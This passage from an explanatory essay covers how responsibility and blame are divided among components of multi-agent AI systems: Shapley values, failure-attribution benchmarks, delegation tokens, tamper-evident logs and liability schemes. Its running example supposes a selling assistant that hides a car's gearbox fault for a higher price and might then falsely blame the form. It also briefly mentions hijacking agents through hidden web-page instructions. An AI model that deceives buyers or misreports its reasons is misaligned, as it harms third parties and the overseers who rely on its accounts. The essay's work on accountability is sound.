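| Planner, checker 1, checker 2 | Checker 1 |
| Planner, checker 2, checker 1 | Checker 2 |
| Checker 1, planner, checker 2 | Planner |
| Checker 2, planner, checker 1 | Planner |
| Checker 1, checker 2, planner | Planner |
| Checker 2, checker 1, planner | Planner |

The planner completes the harm in four of the six orders, and each checker completes it in one. The formula gives the same shares. For checker 1, only the group containing just the planner contributes to the sum, and its weight is 1! × 1! / 3!, or 1/6.

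| | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 2/3 |
| Checker 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Checker 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close a component came to being decisive. Several components can be decisive at once, so the degrees need not add up to 1. If the system had required both approvals, for instance, all three components would have a degree of 1. The Shapley value divides a fixed total among the contributors. If different companies had supplied the components and had to share the buyer's loss of 2,000 euros, the planner's supplier would pay about 1,333 euros and the other two about 333 each.

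*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that degrees of responsibility are meant to be comparable across different models, while a Shapley value compares the players within one model. This makes the degree more useful to a designer. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to measure fault tolerance, since a component with a degree of 1 can cause a failure without any other fault. A designer could compare the fault tolerance of two versions of the assistant before deploying either.

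Both measures give each checker a smaller share of responsibility as redundant checkers are added. If the assistant had ten checkers that passed everything, each would have a degree of only 1/10 and a Shapley value of 1/110. A company could therefore make every checker look nearly blameless by adding more useless ones. The person who decided that one approval was enough would have no share, because the calculation covers only the components that the investigator has listed. Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem similarly left out the company that set the loop running.

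### Knowledge, duty and capacity

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements require. They do deal with knowledge, through a separate measure. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(situation) × degree of responsibility in that situation.

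In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets and the others have blanks, but nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have the live bullets, all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

For software, we can replace beliefs with the information a component had. Suppose that 5 per cent of advertisements are misleading, and that the second checker passes a misleading one 10 per cent of the time. When the first checker passes a misleading advertisement, its degree of responsibility is 1 if the second blocks it and 1/2 if the second passes it. Without the garage report, the first checker's degree of blame for passing Ana's advertisement is

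0.05 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.0475.

With the report, the advertisement is certainly misleading, and the figure rises to 0.95. The checker's causal contribution is the same in both cases.

The degree of blame then depends largely on whether it is calculated from what an agent knew or from what it should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor was unaware of the danger, his degree of blame is 0 based on what he knew, but high if he should have read about the side effect and measured the patient's blood pressure. Ana's unopened garage report raises the same question, and the formula can't be used to answer it, because someone must first decide whether a seller ought to open such a message.

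Duties also depend on a component's role, which the Shapley value ignores. One of its defining conditions, symmetry, requires that components with the same causal contribution get the same share. Suppose the first checker's job is to catch misleading advertisements, while the second's is only to check spelling. Each still gets 1/6, although only the first failed at its job.

Treating the spelling checker's approval as proper conduct and leaving it out of the division does not correct this. Its approval would then publish the advertisement whatever the honesty checker did, so the planner's share would rise to 1 and the honesty checker's would fall to 0, even though the honesty checker neglected its only duty. A causal share can therefore be far too low as a measure of blame. In this case, much of the blame belongs to whoever let a spelling check authorise publication.

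*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that considers what is normal or typical, since this is known to affect what people call a cause. If honesty checkers normally block such advertisements, this one's approval is unusual, which helps explain why people would single it out. However, a checker that always fails would make failure normal without reducing its duty.

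Components may also be able to prevent a harm only by acting together. If each checker could be sure that the other would pass the advertisement, each could say that blocking it would have made no difference. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) first measures the blameworthiness of groups, then divides it among the members with the Shapley value, which it shows is the only division with certain desirable properties. An earlier definition by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner judged agents singly, and so missed cases where a group could easily have changed the outcome by coordinating. The two checkers could easily have stopped the advertisement together, so neither is excused by the fact that the other would have passed it.

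Capacity matters too. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, take account of how well each agent could have prevented the outcome. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with a probability of 0.2 and the second with a probability of 0.6. The value of a group is now the probability of a crash if its members act as they did and the others do their best to avoid one:

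| Cars that act as they did | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Only the first | 0.6 |
| Only the second | 0.2 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley formula gives the first car

½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64,

and the second

½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, not 1, because the remaining 0.12 was unavoidable. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, each would have a share of 0, which is how we normally treat an accident.

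This seems right for judging what the cars did at the junction, but it rewards earlier neglect. If the first car's owner had let its brakes deteriorate as badly as the second's, its share would fall from 0.64 to 0.32. The measure also assumes that each agent can observe the state of the system. A checker that sees only the text could have stopped Ana's advertisement by blocking every advertisement, so the harm would count as avoidable, although no useful checker would do that. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, and these cases show why their formula should not be treated as a measure of it.

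None of these calculations measures intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes separate measures of agency and intention that investigators could apply after an autonomous system causes harm. The measure of intention could help distinguish a planner that left the gearbox out to get a higher price from one that left it out because the form had no field for it.

### Finding the faulty step in a real system

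Applying any of these formulas requires knowing what would have happened if a component had acted differently. With language-model agents, engineers can sometimes find out by experiment. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that has an agent redo one step of a failed run, lets the run continue, and measures how much the probabilities of the possible outcomes change. Where steps interact, the tool estimates the Shapley value. Calculating the value exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of components grows. With 30 components, the formula covers more than 500 million groups for each one.

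Engineers can't always rerun a failure, especially if it involved a real buyer or a website that has since changed. Most studies therefore test whether a language model can find the mistake by reading the record of the run. This work began with Who&When, a dataset that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, of which *StepFinder* (2026) counts 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-crafted ones. Each run is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

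Early results were poor. *AgenTracer* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models were generally less than 10 per cent accurate. To improve on this, the researchers trained a small model on failures they had created or labelled by replaying runs with changes. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are now old.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods using the same newer models. The paper's own method, also called DeFA, first maps which steps used information from which earlier steps. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces the source and effects of each error, and tries to determine which correction would have turned failure into success. In one run, a web-browsing agent correctly retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out *Demon Slayer* when comparing two rankings, and at step 19 the system answered five films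 instead of six. DeFA correctly traced the failure to step 16 rather than step 19, where the wrong answer appeared.

The researchers also tested the methods on 300 text runs from a second dataset, *Who&When Pro* (2026), which has 12,326 failed runs. With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA and the three methods from the original Who&When study had these accuracies:

| Method | Agent, Who&When | Step, Who&When | Agent, Pro | Step, Pro |
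|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Check one step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Repeatedly halve the record | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

(The agent figures for Pro cover only the 89 runs from systems with several agents.)

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent usually acts several times. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. A company deciding which supplier to call may need only the agent, but an engineer needs the step. The simplest method, reading the whole record at once, came within three steps of the mistake in 68.5 per cent of Who&When runs, close to DeFA's 71.7 per cent.

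### Why the methods make mistakes

The length of a run is one reason. DeFA found the exact step in 45.8 per cent of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2 per cent of those with 33 to 130. In a long run, an error's effects may appear many steps later, and a method can easily identify the symptom as the cause.

Deng and colleagues also report where DeFA goes wrong. In 16.8 per cent of runs, the correct step was not among the candidates for the final decision. In another 30.5 per cent, the correct step was a candidate but the model chose a different one. The harder part is therefore to distinguish the step that introduced an error from the steps that passed it on. When the researchers kept the same candidates but removed the information about how errors had spread, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent.

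Incomplete records make this worse. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports that existing datasets contain agents' outputs but not their inputs and context, and that adding these improved accuracy by up to 76.5 per cent. Someone with only the text that Ana's checkers approved could not tell whether either checker had received the garage report.

Experts also disagree about which steps are faulty. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every faulty step in 289 failed runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the steps that anyone had marked, and 56.1 per cent were marked by only one expert. The experts often had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

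In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at this task largely because the datasets allowed only one right answer. They had each model look for faulty steps three times, ranked the steps by how often the model marked them, and scored this ranking from 0 to 1 by how well it matched the experts' combined ranking. On hand-crafted systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for a random ranking. This is good evidence that models can find plausible faults, but finding them is easier than naming the decisive step, so the result does not show that the earlier scores were mistaken.

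*Who&When Pro* avoids most of this disagreement by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), it inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails, so the faulty step is known. The higher scores on Pro suggest that doubtful labels had contributed to the earlier, lower scores. But Pro's runs also seem to be shorter, and an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one.

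Both datasets have the same weakness as the simple counterfactual test. In the case with two checkers, the decisive step is the planner's, because correcting either checker alone would not have changed the outcome. A developer who repaired only that step would still have two checkers that pass misleading advertisements. The datasets also contain only runs that failed at their task. Ana's assistant was asked to sell a car and sold it for 9,000 euros, so its run would count as a success and be left out.

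The methods are already useful for repairs. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to improve the written instructions for agents working on spreadsheets, accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the standard method of analysing failures. But DeFA named the wrong agent in more than a quarter of the Who&When runs. During repairs, such a mistake wastes some of an engineer's time, but in a dispute over who should compensate the buyer, it could make the wrong company pay.

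## Designing systems so that someone can be held to account

Better records would make it easier to find the right company, but people have to set them up before anything goes wrong. They also have to decide in advance who must answer for the system, and make sure that whoever they choose has the power to correct it and the money to pay for harm.

### One instruction, three handovers

Suppose Ana tells her assistant, "Sell my car, but not for less than 8,000 euros." The assistant acts as an orchestrator and gives a sub-agent the job of advertising the car. The sub-agent logs in to a car-sales website and posts the advertisement. An investigator would need to know who authorised this, within what limits and on what information, but some of that can disappear at each handover:

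| Handover | Who authorised it | Limits | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana to the orchestrator | Unclear later if the assistant logs in as Ana | The minimum price exists only as a sentence in a chat | Ana has not read the garage report |
| Orchestrator to sub-agent | The sub-agent has a request, but no proof that it came from Ana | The sub-agent may get access to her whole account | The sub-agent gets the make, age, mileage and price, but not the report |
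| Sub-agent to the website | The website receives a valid login | The website has no record of any limits | The website receives only the finished advertisement |

The first loss is common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations gave AI agents their own identities. The rest ran them on shared keys or employees' credentials. If Ana's assistant used her login, the website's records would suggest that she had posted the advertisement herself.

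The reasons for an action are lost at the second handover. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, points out that logs usually record what a system did but not why it had the authority to do it. The reasons are in prompts and working notes that agents discard when the task ends. One log might show that the orchestrator opened the garage report and another that the sub-agent posted the advertisement, with no record linking the two actions.

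The third handover is to another company, which may refuse to reveal how its software works. As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues had found no deployed protocol that could prove which person had authorised an action after three or four handovers.

### Tying an agent to a person and a set of limits

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to preserve this information. It extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar program read someone's airline bookings, for example. It would work like this for Ana:

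1. She logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed digital token confirming who she is.
2. She registers the assistant, which gets a token describing it.
3. She signs a delegation token that refers to the other two. It states what the assistant may do, when the permission expires and how to revoke it.
4. The assistant presents the tokens to the website, which verifies them before it accepts the advertisement.

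The website would then have evidence of whose agent it was dealing with, instead of relying on appearances. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership from delegation. An owner might allow an agent to trade up to 50,000 dollars until a set time. After that permission expires, the owner is still accountable for the trades.

Limits also have to survive each handover. The usual rule is that permissions may shrink along the chain but never grow. If *P*<sub>0</sub> is what Ana may do, *P*<sub>1</sub> what the orchestrator may do and *P*<sub>2</sub> what the sub-agent may do, then

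*P*<sub>2</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>1</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>0</sub>.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, would require systems to check that the whole chain follows this rule. According to Otsuka and colleagues, this is difficult because services have no shared vocabulary for permissions. If "manage advertisements" includes deleting them on one website but not on another, a program cannot easily tell which permission is wider.

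South and colleagues suggest that the second agent should state its limits as it understands them. In their example, an accounting agent replies that it has read-only access to two columns of a dataset, and the user or the first agent approves this reply before work begins.

Software can enforce limits on resources, such as which e-mails an agent may open or how much it may spend, but an instruction like "don't mislead the buyer" is much harder to enforce. In the car sale, every token could have been valid and the buyer would still have overpaid. Because resource limits are easier to enforce, South and colleagues recommend strict rules for them and treat instructions in ordinary language as guidance.

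### Identifiers and logs

An agent identifier can refer to a model, to an agent with particular instructions and tools, or to one running copy. Copies are hard to tell apart because hundreds of them can present the same credential. An attacker can also take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, and the agent's credentials stay valid. An investigator can therefore use an identifier to trace an agent to the person it acts for, but not to show that the agent was doing what that person wanted.

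Logs are useful only if nobody can secretly rewrite them. One method gives each entry *e*<sub>i</sub> a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *H*(*e*<sub>i</sub>, *h*<sub>i−1</sub>).

If someone changes entry 12, its fingerprint and all the later ones no longer match. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so somebody else should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. This method reveals changes to a log, but not whether the entries were true or complete when written.

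Solozobov recommends recording three things at each handover: the task and its constraints, what the recipient was authorised to do, and which agent produced which part of the result. In Ana's case, these records would show that the orchestrator had given the sub-agent a task without the garage report. Agents would also record which rules they had checked. Language models can generate made-up reasons afterwards, so ordinary software would have to confirm those checks.

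Even this would leave gaps. Solozobov rated systems on whether they automatically produce six kinds of evidence, relying on judgement rather than measurement. In these ratings, rule-based systems produce five kinds and teams of language-model agents produce none. With the proposed records, the teams would partly produce four.

### Agents that give an account when asked

Few people could read the complete record of a long task, so it helps if an agent can explain what it did. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) want agents to be able to explain their actions and to demand explanations from other agents. The process has three phases: the agent reports what it did, the questioner asks for more detail, and the questioner then reaches a judgement and chooses any remedy. A remedy might correct the result, compensate someone, penalise the agent or prevent a repetition.

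In their invented example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake because an obstacle missing from its map blocked the way. The human operator asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot replies that its rules allow this only when its map is at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the limit to one hour and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later several drones stop working, and the operator's supervisor finds that the operator had not consulted a technician.

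The main attraction of the idea is that the robot's answer led directly to a rule someone could fix. The drone example shows that a hasty remedy can cause the next failure, so the person who demands an account should also have to give one.

Real agents may give less reliable accounts of what they did. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, note that the reasoning a model writes down does not always match what happens inside it. Ana's assistant might blame the form for omitting the gearbox fault even if the assistant had left it out to get a higher price. Its explanation would be useful, but an investigator should check it against the log. A person or company would still have to pay the buyer.

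### One named person

Many businesses use a chart called a RACI matrix to assign tasks. Several people can work on a task, but only one of them is accountable for it and has the authority to say yes or no. Naming that person in advance prevents everyone from blaming someone else afterwards.

The danger is that a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the organisation and its technology. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding human experts to a chain of agents merely to absorb liability.

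Suppose the company behind Ana's assistant names an employee who must approve 600 advertisements in an eight-hour day. She has 48 seconds for each one and sees only the text. She would be named as the approver of Ana's advertisement but have no realistic chance of finding the fault. Asking her to approve more steps would make this worse, because people who receive constant requests start approving them automatically. Tomašev and colleagues would save demanding checks for uncertain or high-stakes decisions.

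It is fair to hold a named person to account only if she has the relevant information, enough time and the power to stop the system. In Braham and van Hees's theorem, the power to force any outcome prevents responsibility voids and fragmentation, and naming someone as responsible does not give her that power.

### The organisation that deploys the agent

An organisation usually has more control over a system than any one employee. It chooses the model, sets the permissions and keeps the logs, and it is more likely to be able to pay. The Air Canada decision held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

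For longer chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that pass liability back one step at a time. If company A hires B and B hires C, B answers to A for the whole task, including C's part. If C's mistake harms A, A claims compensation from B, and B claims it from C. B also monitors C's work and sends A a signed report, so A mainly has to verify that B monitors properly.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* also proposes "liability firebreaks" for long chains of delegation. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. An agent that owns nothing cannot pay damages, so a company would have to cover them if the agent accepted liability.

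Contracts work less well for outsiders. Ana's buyer has no contract with the companies behind her assistant, so he could not use this chain of claims. A company in the middle could also go bankrupt and leave the others unable to recover their losses.

### The collective as a firm

Agents with different owners may work together so closely that nobody can trace a harm to any one of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest company law as a model, since it can hold a firm liable as a single entity rather than holding its employees liable individually. They think similar legal and technical structures could work for collections of agents.

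But a firm has a bank account, managers and a registered address. If the law treated all the agents in the car sale as one firm, that firm would have none of these, and the buyer's own agent would be part of the firm he was suing.

*Distributional AGI Safety* suggests two sources of compensation for harm. One is insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents. The other is a bond that an agent deposits before a high-stakes task. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the agent loses the bond, and the money goes to the victim or an insurance pool.

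Bonds would have to be large to deter cheating. Suppose hiding a fault earns a seller an extra 2,000 euros, which the seller keeps even if caught, and the overseer catches one case in ten. The average penalty exceeds the gain only if the bond *B* satisfies

0.1 × *B* > 2,000,

so the bond must be more than 20,000 euros, over twice the price of Ana's car. Insurance seems more practical for ordinary sales.

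The proposed sanctions include revoking an agent's credentials and freezing its deposit. Revocation achieves little if the owner can start an identical copy under a new name. The proposal therefore ties the identifier of every agent, including agents created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. This is sensible, but it means the sanctions ultimately work through people and companies.

A collective fund could compensate victims when nobody can work out each owner's share of the liability. The fund should not replace the owners' liability, or they could use the collective to avoid being held liable. It is better to hold the deploying organisation to account by default, with a named person inside it who can actually stop the system.

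### What is in use

Most of these measures are still proposals. The first four rows of this table follow Otsuka and colleagues, who describe the position in April 2026:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Permission for one agent to use one service | In use through OAuth 2.0 |
| Short-lived credentials for running programs | In use, including at the payments company Block |
| Proof of authority across several handovers | Drafts only |
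| Shared log formats for different organisations | In development, with none widely adopted |
| Agents that give and demand accounts | Research agenda |
| Bonds, insurance and firm-like liability for collections of agents | Proposed |

One draft standard for agent credentials still had "TODO Security" where its discussion of security risks should be. Block's system shows that a large company can run such credentials in production, but it doesn't show that they have helped anyone investigate a harm.

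The available measurements concern oversight. In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, organisations reported 82 per cent confidence in their ability to govern their agents, but on average they monitored or secured 47.1 per cent of those agents. Only 24.4 per cent of organisations could fully see how their agents communicated with each other.

Access to websites could give developers a reason to design agents for accountability. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, propose that platforms should have to admit certified agents but could refuse others. To be certified, an agent would need revocable authorisation from its user and records that others could audit. In their simulations, this arrangement does better than giving either platforms or users complete control, but the simulations use illustrative values and do not estimate its effects on any real platform.

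### Privacy and cost

The records that make an agent accountable also reveal a lot about its user. A log that proved Ana's assistant had opened the garage report might also list her medical e-mails. An identity provider that checks every token could track which services her agent uses. Pattison and colleagues want agents to tell platforms whom they act for, which would give even a pricing service her name.

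Ana could avoid some of this by using a different pseudonym for each service, or credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that the timing and pattern of checks can still expose what agents are doing. Investigators need to connect events across agents, while privacy requires keeping those events separate, and no framework Otsuka and colleagues examined fully meets both needs.

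Strong checks also add expense and delay. Users may have to sign in separately for each service, and some cryptographic proofs need considerable extra computing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that safety could become a luxury good if only wealthier users can afford well-checked agents, and recommends a minimum standard for everyone. Strict requirements can also backfire. If a company blocks agents that lack approved credentials, employees may run them outside its systems, where nobody logs what the agents do.

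Cranefield and Oren add that investigations use resources, and that each one can add another layer of bureaucracy. A taxi that arrives one minute later than promised rarely justifies an inquiry, unless the passenger misses an expensive flight. Record-keeping should also be in proportion to what is at stake. For Ana's sale, a signed permission and a private list of the documents used for the advertisement would probably be enough. An agent that controls hospital equipment would need much more detailed records.
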